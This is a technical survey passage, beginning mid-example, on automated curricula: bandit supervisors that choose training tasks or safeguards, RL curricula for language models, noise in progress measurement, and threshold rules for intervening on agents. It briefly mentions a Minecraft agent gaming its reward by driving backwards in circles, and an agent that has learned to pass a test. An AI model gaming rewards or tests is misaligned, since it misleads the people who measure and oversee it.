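3. The new estimate for B is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.032.
4. The next choice is a random one and falls on A. The agent scored 0.95 there last time and now scores 0.55, so the payoff is −0.40 and the new estimate is 0.1 × (−0.40) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.04.
5. In absolute value, the estimates are now 0.04, 0.032 and 0.01, so the supervisor picks A again.

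Without the absolute value, A would rank last, and the agent would return to it only by chance. Even with it, the supervisor can leave A too soon. If practice lifts the score on A from 0.55 to 0.75, the payoff is +0.20 and the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × (−0.04) = −0.016. The fall and the recovery partly cancel out, so the supervisor goes back to B while the agent is still improving quickly on A and is 20 points short of its old level.

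A single change in score is also a noisy payoff. Two of the other methods fit a straight line through ten scores and use its slope as the payoff. The last method keeps the ten most recent payoffs for each task, draws one at random for each, and picks the task with the largest draw. It therefore explores without a separate setting for how often to choose a task at random.

Matiisen and colleagues tested the methods on a small neural network learning to add numbers of up to nine digits. When the tasks differed only in the maximum number of digits, the methods reached 99 percent accuracy sooner than both uniform practice (every task equally often) and the best hand-made curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform practice was competitive. Using the absolute value helped nearly every method, but no method was best in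 both settings.

They also trained an agent to navigate Minecraft mazes with five levels of difficulty. Agents that practised only the hardest maze learned nothing. The supervisor with a fitted slope did about as well as a carefully tuned manual curriculum and much better than uniform practice. But the averages come from three runs and leave out some that failed. In the easiest maze, the agent could earn almost the full reward by driving backwards in circles, and a penalty for reversing did not always stop this. A supervisor that receives only the score cannot distinguish this behaviour from skill.

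### Measuring progress on the training data

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, measured progress without separate tests. They compared the network's error on a batch of examples just before and just after it trained on that batch. This difference, the *prediction gain*, requires one extra evaluation of the batch. They divided it by the time the batch took, since a task that teaches a little in a short time may be more useful than one that teaches somewhat more but takes longer.

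Their bandit algorithm, Exp3.S, keeps a weight $w_i$ for each of $N$ tasks and picks task $i$ with probability

$$\pi(i) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}} + \frac{\epsilon}{N}$$

The second term guarantees every task a minimum share of the choices. The supervisor divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose the task, then adds a small multiple of the result to that task's weight. A payoff of 1 from a task with probability 0.05 counts as 20, which makes up for the nineteen times in twenty when the supervisor chooses something else. The supervisor also moves a little weight from each task to the others, so a task with a long run of low payoffs can recover quickly.

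Algorithms in this family have guarantees that hold even if an opponent sets the payoffs. Matiisen and colleagues found that these algorithms performed poorly, and attributed this to the algorithms' lack of assumptions. The payoffs from a learning agent usually change smoothly and are not set by an opponent.

Prediction gain, which measures progress on the batch the network has just trained on, is biased. Graves and colleagues showed that, for small updates, its expected value equals the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradient, the direction in which each example pushes the network's weights. If two tasks teach equally well, the supervisor will therefore prefer the one whose gradients vary more. Measuring on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but adds random error. The biased measure still worked better in their experiments. On twenty question-answering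 tasks, it clearly beat uniform practice in both speed and number of tasks completed, while the unbiased measure gave a smaller improvement.

In another test, a network had to copy a sequence of bits a given number of times, with 169 combinations of length and repetitions. Training directly on the hardest combination failed. The best payoff was an estimate of how much more information the network's weights held after an update. With it, the network solved the hardest task about twice as fast as with uniform practice. Several other payoffs were much worse than uniform practice. Graves and colleagues called uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest also dominate its updates, so uniform sampling already acts as a curriculum, though it wastes some examples.

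### Choosing problems for a language model

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning after teaching them to predict text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a bandit for this setting. Its arms are categories of problems, such as difficulty levels.

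The payoff is the average absolute *advantage*. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, and the training algorithm in their main experiments also divides it by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model solves the problem with probability $p$. The standard deviation of the reward is then $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a correct answer has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and a wrong one has $-p/\sigma$. Weighting the absolute values by how often each occurs gives

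$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sigma} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sigma} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\sigma} = 2\sigma$$

The payoff is 1 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.6 at 10 or 90 percent, and 0.2 at 99 percent, so the supervisor favours problems that the model solves about half the time. Here too, forgetting leads to more practice, because a category's payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.92 if its success rate slips from 95 to 70 percent.

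The training algorithm already computes the advantages, so the payoff needs no extra tests. Chen and colleagues update the estimate for each category with the same weighted average as Matiisen and colleagues, which they call TD(0) after a standard method for estimating future reward. They pick categories with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the estimate and a higher "temperature" $\tau$ makes the choice more random. A training batch contains problems from several categories, so the supervisor can learn about several arms in a single step.

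They trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. Zebra is a logic puzzle, and in ARC-1D the model must find the rule behind three examples. The models trained on the three easiest levels of each puzzle, and the table shows their accuracy on a harder level they had not practised. The other tests are mathematics problems, the hardest of which come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). All figures are percentages.

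| Test | 3B: random order | 3B: easy to hard | 3B: bandit | 7B: random order | 7B: easy to hard | 7B: bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, harder level | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra, harder level | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D, harder level | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
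| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

With the smaller model, the bandit beat random order on all six tests, but by less than a point on two of them. With the larger model, it did better on three and worse on three. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle hard problems and needs less guidance. The smaller model's 33 percent relative gain on AIME amounts to only about 24 correct answers instead of 18 in 240 attempts, since the test has 30 problems and each model tried each one eight times. The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint, which inflates every method's score, probably most for the most erratic method.

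The clearest case for adapting came from training the smaller model on all three puzzles at once, with nine arms for the combinations of puzzle and difficulty. Under random order, accuracy on Countdown collapsed midway through training, but under the bandit it stayed stable.

The absolute advantage indicates how strongly an update changes the model, but not whether the change helps. If a model can only guess the answers to some yes-or-no questions, it will be right half the time however long it trains on them, and those questions will keep the highest possible payoff.

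### Paying for improvement

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, tie the payoff to improvement itself. After each update, their supervisor goes back to the answers the model has just written and checks how much more or less likely the updated model is to write them. For a problem $x$ with answers $y$, the payoff is

$$u_x = p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(y)\,A(y)\big]$$

where the average runs over answers from the model before the update, $\rho(y)$ is the updated model's probability of writing $y$ divided by the old model's, $A$ is the advantage (this time without division by the standard deviation), and $p(x)$ is the problem's share of the final test.

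Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are correct, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the update makes each correct answer 10 percent more likely and each wrong one 10 percent less likely, the average of the advantage times the probability ratio is (4 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.05, an estimated gain of five percentage points. The opposite update would give −0.05, but the absolute advantage is 0.5 in both cases.

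The supervisor then adjusts its probabilities by *online mirror descent*, which raises expected payoff while penalising large changes to the probabilities. In the simplest form, this multiplies each problem's probability by $e^{\eta \hat{U}}$ and rescales them all to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat{U}$ is the estimated payoff divided by the probability of having chosen the problem, the same correction as in Exp3.S. With four equally likely problems and a step size of 2, the gain of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The problem's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49, and its probability rises from 25 to 33 percent. (This leaves out $p(x)$, which is the same for every problem and can go into the step size.)

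A table of probabilities becomes unwieldy with 30,000 problems, most of which the model will see rarely or never. Gu and colleagues therefore use a small language model as the supervisor, which reads each problem and scores it. Learning from one problem can then change its scores for similar ones, and nobody has to sort problems into categories. At each step, the supervisor picks 256 problems from 2,048 drawn at random.

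Gu and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling, Chen and colleagues' bandit, and PCL, which predicts the model's success rate on each problem and picks problems near 50 percent. The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached in its first 100 training steps.

| Test | Uniform | Chen and colleagues | PCL | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
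| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Countdown, hard | 41.0 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Zebra, hard | 30.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 34.5 |
| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| ARC-1D, hard | 19.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 31.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Their method beat uniform sampling on seven of the eight tests, with large gains on ARC-1D. On AIME, it solved nine problems, compared with seven for uniform sampling. The older bandit beat uniform sampling on only four tests, by a wide margin on Countdown and by about a point on the other two. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so an independent test might show a smaller gap between the two methods. The supervisor also increased training time by 9 to 19 percent, depending on the model and the task.

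Gu and colleagues prove that their payoff estimate is unbiased, but the proof treats the updated model as fixed. The training algorithm actually computes the update from the same answers that the supervisor then rescores, so the estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that prediction gain is.

They also prove a bound on regret after $T$ steps:

$$\text{Reg}_T \le O\big(T^{2/3}\, V_T^{1/3}\big)$$

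$V_T$ is the sum, over the run, of the largest change in any problem's payoff from one step to the next. If this total stays fixed, a run eight times as long halves the average regret per step. If payoffs keep drifting at a steady rate, the average never shrinks and the bound is of little use. The proof applies to a simplified algorithm that keeps a table of probabilities and restarts at intervals. The proof also leaves out the regret from forced random choices, which grows in proportion to run length.

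A schedule could have zero regret in this sense and still be poor, because the bound compares each choice only with the best one available for the agent as it was at that moment. Practising other problems earlier might have produced a much better agent by then, but the bound does not account for this.

### Supervisors that plan ahead

A supervisor trained by reinforcement learning can in principle take this into account, because it learns to value each choice by all its later effects. Researchers call this version of the supervisor's problem a *curriculum MDP*, in which the state is the agent's current knowledge and the action is the next task.

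In *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, Schraner (2022) trained the supervisor and the agent at the same time, each with its own neural network. Both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far one update can change a policy. He reports that these agents needed less experience to learn than agents trained without a curriculum.

His earlier experiments provide a baseline for such a supervisor. In simulated eleven-a-side football against a strong opponent, training without a curriculum ended with an average return of −1.4. Raising the opponent's strength by a fixed amount every 100 training iterations ended at −0.48. Raising it by a much smaller amount whenever the agent's average return passed 0.9 ended at +1. The two rules differ in both step size and timing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from responding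 to the agent's performance. But a simple hand-written threshold rule improved the average return by 2.4 over training without a curriculum.

Learning to plan is hard because the supervisor gets very little data. On the frozen lake, one agent's entire training would give it eleven decisions. It cannot repeat a decision to see what another choice would have done, because the agent has changed since then. It also sees the final outcome only once, and has to work out which of the eleven decisions contributed to it.

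Instability arises because the supervisor and the agent learn at the same time. Each change in the supervisor's policy changes what the agent practises, and each change in the agent alters the results of the supervisor's actions. What the supervisor learned from a beginner may be wrong for the same agent a few blocks later. Gu and colleagues' supervisor doesn't plan ahead, but it is also a neural network that learns alongside the agent. To keep training stable, they ignored its choices for the first 20 steps, phased them in over the next five, and limited the size of its updates. Training still became unstable when they used 8,192 candidates per step instead of 2,048.

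*Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) takes an intermediate approach with a *contextual bandit*, a bandit that receives some information before each choice. Here the information is a description of the agent's policy, taken from the internal state of a second network that learns to imitate the agent. The supervisor groups similar policies by these descriptions and runs a separate bandit for each group. A task's payoff drifts mainly because the agent changes, so old payoffs become useful again once the supervisor has identified which group the current policy belongs to.

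Each group of policies has its own bandit, which learns separately from the others, so the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of groups. With ten groups, it is about three times as large as with one. Treating similar policies as one group keeps the number down. With this grouping, Wang and colleagues prove a bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$, assuming that a small change in the policy's description changes a task's expected payoff only slightly. This assumption excludes sudden breakthroughs. The proof also describes a policy by a single number between 0 and 1, while the real descriptions are long lists of numbers.

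The reported results in simulated football and other team games are better than those of earlier methods, but the agents also had new ways to communicate and reuse skills, so the results don't isolate the supervisor's contribution. In a single run, an agent may also leave a group before the supervisor has learned much about that group. The method should help most when an agent forgets and falls back to an earlier state, which CISR's one-way sequence cannot handle.

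### When the arms are safeguards

The arms can also be safeguards, with the agent's progress on the real task as the payoff, but that payoff should no longer be an absolute value. In the worked example, the score on task A fell while the agent was practising other tasks, and more practice on A was the remedy. When the score on the real task falls during a block under some safeguard, the safeguard is a likely cause, and using the absolute value would keep the agent under it. The absolute advantage has a similar problem, since it favours conditions in which the agent fails half the time. The signed payoff of Gu and colleagues suits safeguards better, provided that the supervisor measures improvement on the real task and not only on the altered one.

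Exploration is a harder problem. With five safeguards and the 5 percent random choice that Graves and colleagues used, Exp3.S uses each safeguard in at least 1 percent of blocks on average. Over 1,000 blocks, the worst safeguard gets about ten, even if the supervisor learns early how bad it is. When the choices are practice tasks, this takes up only 1 percent of the computing time, but a safeguard that lets a robot fall down stairs would allow falls during all ten blocks. Removing the random choices doesn't solve this, because the supervisor starts with no information about the safeguards, and one that was useless for a beginner may be the right one later.

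The supervisor can instead explore only within a set of safe arms. The regret analysis by Gu and colleagues uses the necessary arithmetic for another purpose. At each step, unavailable arms get a probability of zero and the supervisor rescales the rest. If three safeguards have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the other two go to 0.6 and 0.4. The supervisor must then divide payoffs by these new probabilities, or it will misjudge both arms. Their proof assumes that the available arms are determined at random. A safe set that depends on the agent's behaviour breaks that assumption, so the regret bound would need a new proof. Even then, it would compare the supervisor only with the best safe arm.

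Somebody still has to decide which arms are safe. CISR's interventions were safe by design, so the bandit in Turchetta and colleagues' comparison produced poor agents on the lake but no accidents. Without such a design, safety has to be shown through trials. If a safeguard has let through no accidents in $n$ independent episodes, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its accident rate is about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 clean episodes to show that the rate is below 1 percent. The result also applies only to agents like the one in the trials, since a barrier that stops a slow robot early in training may not stop it once it has learned to run.

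A supervisor can collect this evidence with fewer accidents by running the untested safeguard with a stricter one behind it and counting how often the stricter one has to act. The supervisor should keep that count separate from the payoff, because an agent can improve quickly under a safeguard that sometimes fails, and in a combined score, fast learning could offset accidents.

The restriction can also exclude the most useful safeguard. In the moon-landing task, allowing only safeguards with at most one training failure per agent would have left the supervisor with just the narrow funnel. Agents that stayed under the narrow funnel throughout training landed much less reliably than agents that moved on to the wide one. A supervisor could avoid much of this loss by adding the wide funnel to its options once the agent flew well, but it would have to judge safety separately for each stage of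 training.

A supervisor of safeguards may also have too few decisions to learn from, whereas the language-model bandits choose hundreds of problems at every step. With eleven blocks, three safeguards and a random choice one time in ten, the supervisor has only about a 31 percent chance of ever trying a given safeguard that it would otherwise not choose. Shorter blocks would give it more decisions, but each block would show less progress against the same measurement noise. If the agent trains in many copies of a simulator at once, the supervisor can use different safeguards in different copies, as in the batch version of Matiisen and colleagues' POMDP. But all the copies train the same agent, so it is harder to tell which safeguard produced the improvement.

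## How much evidence of progress is enough to act on?

If training blocks are too short, test results depend mostly on chance and the supervisor reacts to luck. The amount of testing or waiting needed to prevent this depends on how fast the agent improves and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The noise in learning progress

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its episodes and the supervisor tests it on $n$ of them. The *standard error*, the typical size of the random error in the measured rate, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a success rate of 50 percent, 100 episodes give a standard error of 5 points. Learning progress has the errors of two such scores, so its standard error is

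$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 7 points.

Suppose the agent truly gains 2 points per block. By a common convention, a difference is treated as distinguishable from noise once it reaches two standard errors. Detecting the gain from one block therefore requires a standard error of 1 point, which takes 5,000 episodes per test. Alternatively, the supervisor can keep running 100 episodes per test and compare tests that are more blocks apart. The gain grows by 2 points per block while the standard error stays at about 7 points, so the gain reaches two standard errors after just over seven blocks. Running four times as many episodes per test would halve that wait.

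Both figures are optimistic. When the true gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain falls below that threshold half the time. For an 80 percent chance of exceeding it, the supervisor needs to run about 10,000 episodes per test or wait ten blocks. An agent that has stopped improving will still exceed the threshold by chance in about 2 percent of comparisons, so a supervisor that makes 50 comparisons should expect about one false sign of progress.

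Successive measurements of progress also share a test score, so an error in that score raises one measurement and lowers the other. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 50 percent, but after scoring 50 it scores 43 by bad luck. Its progress looks like −7 points, and on the next test it will probably look like about +7. If the supervisor changed the safeguard after the bad score, the recovery would look like the effect of the change. A supervisor that intervenes after bad scores will therefore overrate its interventions on average. It can avoid this by testing the agent again before it intervenes and using the new score as the baseline.

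Testing on the same starting positions each time also helps, because part of the luck is then common to both scores and cancels out in the difference. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 7 points to 5, the same reduction as doubling the number of episodes.

Accidents are harder to measure than successes because they are rare. An agent that has an accident in 1 percent of episodes has a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-episode test without an accident. If its accident rate doubles, that chance is still 13 percent. To tell the two rates apart at two standard errors, the supervisor needs nearly 1,200 episodes per test.

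### Smoothing and delay

A supervisor can reduce the noise by averaging several tests, but the average responds late to changes. The running average from the bandit methods, with weight $\alpha$ on the newest score, multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ and lags a steady trend by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ blocks. The table shows the result for 100-episode tests and an agent that gains 2 points per block.

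| Weight of the newest score | Standard error (points) | Points behind the true score | Blocks until half of a sudden drop shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 5.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 18 | 7 |

The lag does little harm while the agent improves steadily, since the average rises at the same rate as the true score, but it matters when the agent suddenly gets worse. With a weight of 0.1, if the true score drops 20 points, the average drops only 2 after one block, and the agent goes on doing damage for several more blocks before the problem is clear from the average. A supervisor deciding whether to remove a safeguard may prefer the slow average, because a few extra blocks under protection do little harm. The fast average is better for detecting that an agent has become dangerous, despite its false alarms.

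To measure progress itself, it is more efficient to fit a straight line through all the recent scores than to compare the two at the ends. For $m$ scores, each with standard error $\sigma$, the slope has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{m(m^2-1)}}$$

With seven 100-episode tests, the standard error of the fitted slope is 0.94 points per block, so a gain of 2 points per block can be distinguished from noise after six blocks. With the ten scores that Matiisen and colleagues used, the error is 0.55. The fit assumes steady progress, so the slope will still be positive if the agent reached a plateau three blocks ago.

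### Acting on a belief

A supervisor may be right to act on weak evidence if the possible harm is large and the loss from intervening is small. To see how these two factors combine, suppose the supervisor cannot directly observe whether the agent has picked up a harmful habit, but believes with probability 0.2 that it has. Intervening adds a loss of 1 and removes the habit with probability 0.9. A habit that remains adds a loss of 4.

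If the supervisor's belief in the habit is $b$, leaving the agent alone costs $4b$ on average. Intervening costs $1 + 0.1 \times 4b$, because the habit survives one time in ten. Intervening is cheaper when

$$b > \frac{1}{0.9 \times 4} = 0.278$$

In general, the supervisor should intervene when the probability that the agent has the habit exceeds the cost of the intervention divided by the harm it would prevent, on average, in an agent that has the habit. If an intervention works half as often at the same cost, this threshold doubles. If it costs more than the harm it would prevent, the supervisor should never use it, even when the agent is certain to have the habit.

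At a belief of 0.2, the supervisor should leave the agent alone. It could also run a test. Let the test be right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the agent has the habit. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

$$b' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

Half of the positives are false, because agents without the habit are four times as common as agents with it. But a positive still means a 0.5 probability that the agent has the habit, which is well above the threshold. The table also includes a test that is right only 60 percent of the time.

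| Evidence | Belief in the habit | Cost of leaving the agent alone | Cost of intervening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.200 | 0.80 | 1.08 | Leave alone |
| 80% test, positive | 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.20 | Intervene |
| 80% test, negative | 0.059 | 0.24 | 1.02 | Leave alone |
| 60% test, positive | 0.273 | 1.09 | 1.11 | Leave alone |
| 60% test, two positives | 0.360 | 1.44 | 1.14 | Intervene |

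One positive from the weaker test leaves the belief just below the threshold, and a second raises it above. If the intervention cost 2, the threshold would be 0.556, so one positive from the better test would not be enough either, though two would bring the belief to 0.8.

A test's accuracy depends largely on the number of episodes. Suppose an agent with the habit misbehaves in 10 percent of episodes and an agent without it in 5 percent. If the supervisor runs 100 episodes and counts eight or more incidents as a positive, it catches 79 percent of the agents with the habit and correctly clears 87 percent of the others. With 20 episodes and a threshold of two or more incidents, these figures drop to 61 and 74 percent.

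The starting belief also has a large effect. If only one agent in twenty had the habit, a positive from the 80 percent test would raise the belief only to 0.17, and the supervisor should leave the agent alone. The supervisor needs a source for this starting figure, such as the record of earlier agents. The calculation for two positives also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the test is biased for a particular agent, or the agent has learned to pass it, the second result adds no information.

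### When a test is worth its price

A test is worth running only if some result would change what the supervisor does. Without a test, the supervisor in the example leaves the agent alone at an expected cost of 0.80. The 80 percent test comes out positive 32 percent of the time, and the supervisor then intervenes at an expected cost of 1.20. The rest of the time, the supervisor leaves the agent alone at an expected cost of 0.24. The average expected cost with the test is 0.544, so the test is worth up to 0.256, about a quarter of the cost of the intervention itself.

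The 60 percent test has no value by itself, because the supervisor leaves the agent alone whatever the result. A single test must be right more than 60.6 percent of the time to have any value here. Two 60 percent tests do have some value together, which a supervisor would miss if it judged each test separately. Both come out positive 20 percent of the time, and intervening then saves 0.296, for an average saving of 0.059. If the supervisor runs the second test only after a positive first one, it runs 1.44 tests on average, so the plan is worthwhile if the loss from running each test is less than about 0.04.

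Tests lose their value when the belief is far from the threshold. The 80 percent test can change the decision only if the belief is between 0.088 and 0.606. For the 60 percent test, the range is 0.204 to 0.366, and the starting belief of 0.2 is just below it. Outside a test's range, the supervisor should decide without testing.

Krishnamurthy's *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a related result on how often to test. A decision-maker watches for a change that happens once, at an unknown time, and chooses after each measurement how long to wait before the next. If each measurement carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to measure rarely while the change seems unlikely to have happened, and more often as it seems more likely. A supervisor could follow this pattern by running a few checks that use few resources early on and testing closely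 once something looks wrong.

Human teachers face the same choice. In *Personalized Education at Scale*, Saarinen, Cater and Littman (2018) note that testing students after every lesson is impractical because of the cost of writing and running valid tests and the time they take from students. They propose that a teaching system look for points where it is very uncertain about a student's state, then use a targeted test to distinguish the possibilities.

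### Looking more than one block ahead

The threshold of 0.278 assumes that the supervisor decides once. In a long run it can wait, collect another test result and decide again, and this raises the threshold. Suppose the harm of 4 builds up evenly over ten blocks, and a free 80 percent test will follow the first block. A supervisor that waits for the test and intervenes only if it is positive expects to pay

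$$0.4b + (0.2 + 0.6b) + 0.1 \times 3.6 \times 0.8b + 3.6 \times 0.2b = 0.2 + 2.008b$$

The terms are the harm during the first block, the chance of a positive result (which leads the supervisor to intervene, at a loss of 1), the harm that continues if the intervention fails, and the harm that continues if the test misses the habit. Intervening at once has an expected loss of $1 + 0.4b$. Testing first has the same expected loss at a belief of 0.498, so a supervisor at 0.4 should wait for the test, although it would intervene under the one-step rule.

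A long run can also lower the threshold, because a habit has more time to do harm. If the habit causes a harm of 4 in each of the ten blocks, the total at stake is 40. With a single chance to decide, the supervisor should then intervene at a belief of 0.028. With another free test coming, the threshold rises to 0.075 because waiting brings information, but the supervisor would still intervene on a suspicion that it should ignore in the original example.

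Early in training, agents also often drop harmful habits without intervention. If the agent has an even chance of dropping the habit by itself before it does any harm, the expected harm halves and the one-step threshold doubles to 0.556.

Exact solutions become impractical as the number of decisions grows. The lowest achievable cost, plotted against the belief, consists of straight pieces, and the possible number of pieces grows rapidly. With two actions and two test results, working backwards from the last decision, there are at most 2 pieces, then 8, 128, 32,768 and more than two billion. An algorithm can discard the many pieces that never matter, but exact solutions still work only for small problems. Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which two one-step rules, with suitably adjusted costs, bound the best policy from above and below. Wherever the two rules choose the same action, that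 action is optimal, so only the beliefs where they differ need more work.

### When a threshold rule is the best rule

A threshold rule reduces the policy to one number, which the supervisor can find by trial and error in a simulator without solving the full problem, provided the best policy is a threshold rule.

The case for a threshold rule is strongest when the intervention ends the problem, as when the supervisor stops the run for good. The expected cost of stopping is a straight line in the supervisor's belief that the change has happened. The lowest achievable expected cost is a concave curve (one that never dips below a straight line between two of its points), and it can never lie above the stopping line. If stopping is best at beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, the curve touches the line at both points, so it must also touch it everywhere between them. The beliefs at which stopping is best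 therefore form a single interval. For a change that happens once, that interval includes certainty that the change has happened, so the best policy is to stop once the belief reaches a threshold. This holds whatever form the noise in the tests takes, as long as the supervisor knows the error rates and the chance of a change in each block.

Training usually continues after an intervention, and then more has to be true. Krishnamurthy lists conditions for problems with two hidden states. In terms of the harmful habit, they are roughly these:

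- Having the habit costs more than not having it, whether or not the supervisor intervenes.
- Good test results are relatively more likely from an agent without the habit.
- An agent without the habit now is at least as likely to be without it in the next block, under either action.
- Intervening improves the prospects of an agent with the habit at least as much as those of an agent without it, and compares at least as well on immediate cost.

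The example above meets all of these conditions, but real interventions may not. The hard reset on the frozen lake helped agents that could already cross but was useless for beginners. A supervisor may do best to use such an intervention only on agents of middling skill, which can benefit from it and still have room to improve. The proof also assumes that the tests are equally accurate under both actions. This is often false when the supervisor tests the agent under a safeguard, because the rescues change the score.

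With three or more hidden states, such as *beginner*, *competent* and *competent but reckless*, describing the belief takes at least two numbers instead of one. *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017) shows that, under reasonable conditions, a curve through the space of beliefs replaces the threshold. The curve is harder to find because some pairs of beliefs cannot be ranked from better to worse.

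Krishna, Meshram and Kaza (2026), in *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, explain why a threshold rule, which acts whenever the threat is high enough, may not be optimal even if the value of acting increases with the threat. Their example is a set of remote wildlife sensors, of which only a few can run at a time, and each reveals the state of its site only while it runs. As the likely threat at a site increases, the value of switching the sensor on increases, but so does the value of leaving it off for now. A threshold rule needs the gap between the two values to increase. Suppose acting is worth 1, 3 and 4 in three successively worse situations, and waiting is worth 0, 2.5 and 3.2. Both values increase throughout, but the gap goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.8. If acting is justified only when the gap exceeds 0.7, the decision-maker should act in the first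 and third situations and wait in the second. Krishna and colleagues prevent this by requiring the immediate advantage of acting to grow enough from each state to the next to outweigh any change in future value.

Their sensors reveal the true state whenever they are on, which no test of an agent does. Meshram, Manjunath and Gopalan (2016), in *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits*, study the case in which the decision-maker only ever gets a noisy yes-or-no signal. In general they prove only that the best policy has a threshold except perhaps within a narrow band of beliefs, around the point where acting and not acting bring the same immediate reward. The proof also requires the decision-maker to discount the future heavily enough. A supervisor that cares about the finished agent discounts very little, so the theorem may not cover it. A threshold rule may still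 work well there, but nobody has proved that it is the best one.

A supervisor with no tests between interventions can decide when to intervene by counting blocks. If a safe agent picks up the habit with probability 0.1 in each block, the belief after $k$ blocks is $1 - 0.9^k$, which passes 0.278 in the fourth. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) proves that counting is optimal in a general version of this problem, where a restart puts the system into a random fresh state and reveals that state. The best policy is to restart after a fixed time that depends on the state the last restart revealed. If the states can be ordered from good to bad and worse states tend to lead to worse ones, the best wait is never longer after a worse start.

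The main condition is that the system's expected running cost never falls if it is left alone. Machines usually meet this condition because they wear out. An agent in training usually improves, and if its expected cost only falls with time, the same argument implies that a restart is worthwhile immediately or not at all. Resetting on a fixed timetable therefore suits an agent that drifts or forgets, like the Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues, much better than one early in training. Neither version of the argument covers an agent that improves for a while and then gets worse.

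When the supervisor can intervene only a limited number of times, it needs a separate evidence threshold for each number of interventions left. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves this for the defence of a computer network, provided that alarming observations become relatively more likely during an attack. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) explains that if the evidence justifies acting with few interventions left, it also justifies acting with more. The threshold is therefore highest for the last intervention.

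### Spacing changes that may do harm

The interventions discussed so far either help or do nothing, but replacing an agent with a newly trained version can make things worse. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, ask how to space such replacements. In their setting, an organisation retrains a model as new data arrive. Each new version is better on average, but any particular one may be worse than the version in use. The organisation must set its update schedule before it sees the new versions. This can happen with medical devices, for example, because the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers specify future changes to AI software in advance.

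Let $V$ be the true average performance of a version, $\pi_{m(t)}$ the version in use in period $t$, and $T$ the number of periods. The schedule should solve

$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(\pi_{m(t)})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{number of updates that lower } V] \le \epsilon$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the expected number of bad updates over the whole run. A budget of 0.1 allows, on average, one bad update in every ten runs.

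Zhou and colleagues solve this with records of earlier training runs. For every pair of times $i$ and $j$, they estimate the value of keeping version $i$ in use until $j$. They also estimate the risk of the update as the share of past runs in which version $j$ was worse than version $i$. A schedule is a chain of such pairs, and an algorithm finds the chain with the highest total value whose risks add up to no more than $\epsilon$. The risks can be added even if bad updates tend to occur together, because the average number of bad updates is the sum of the individual risks either way.

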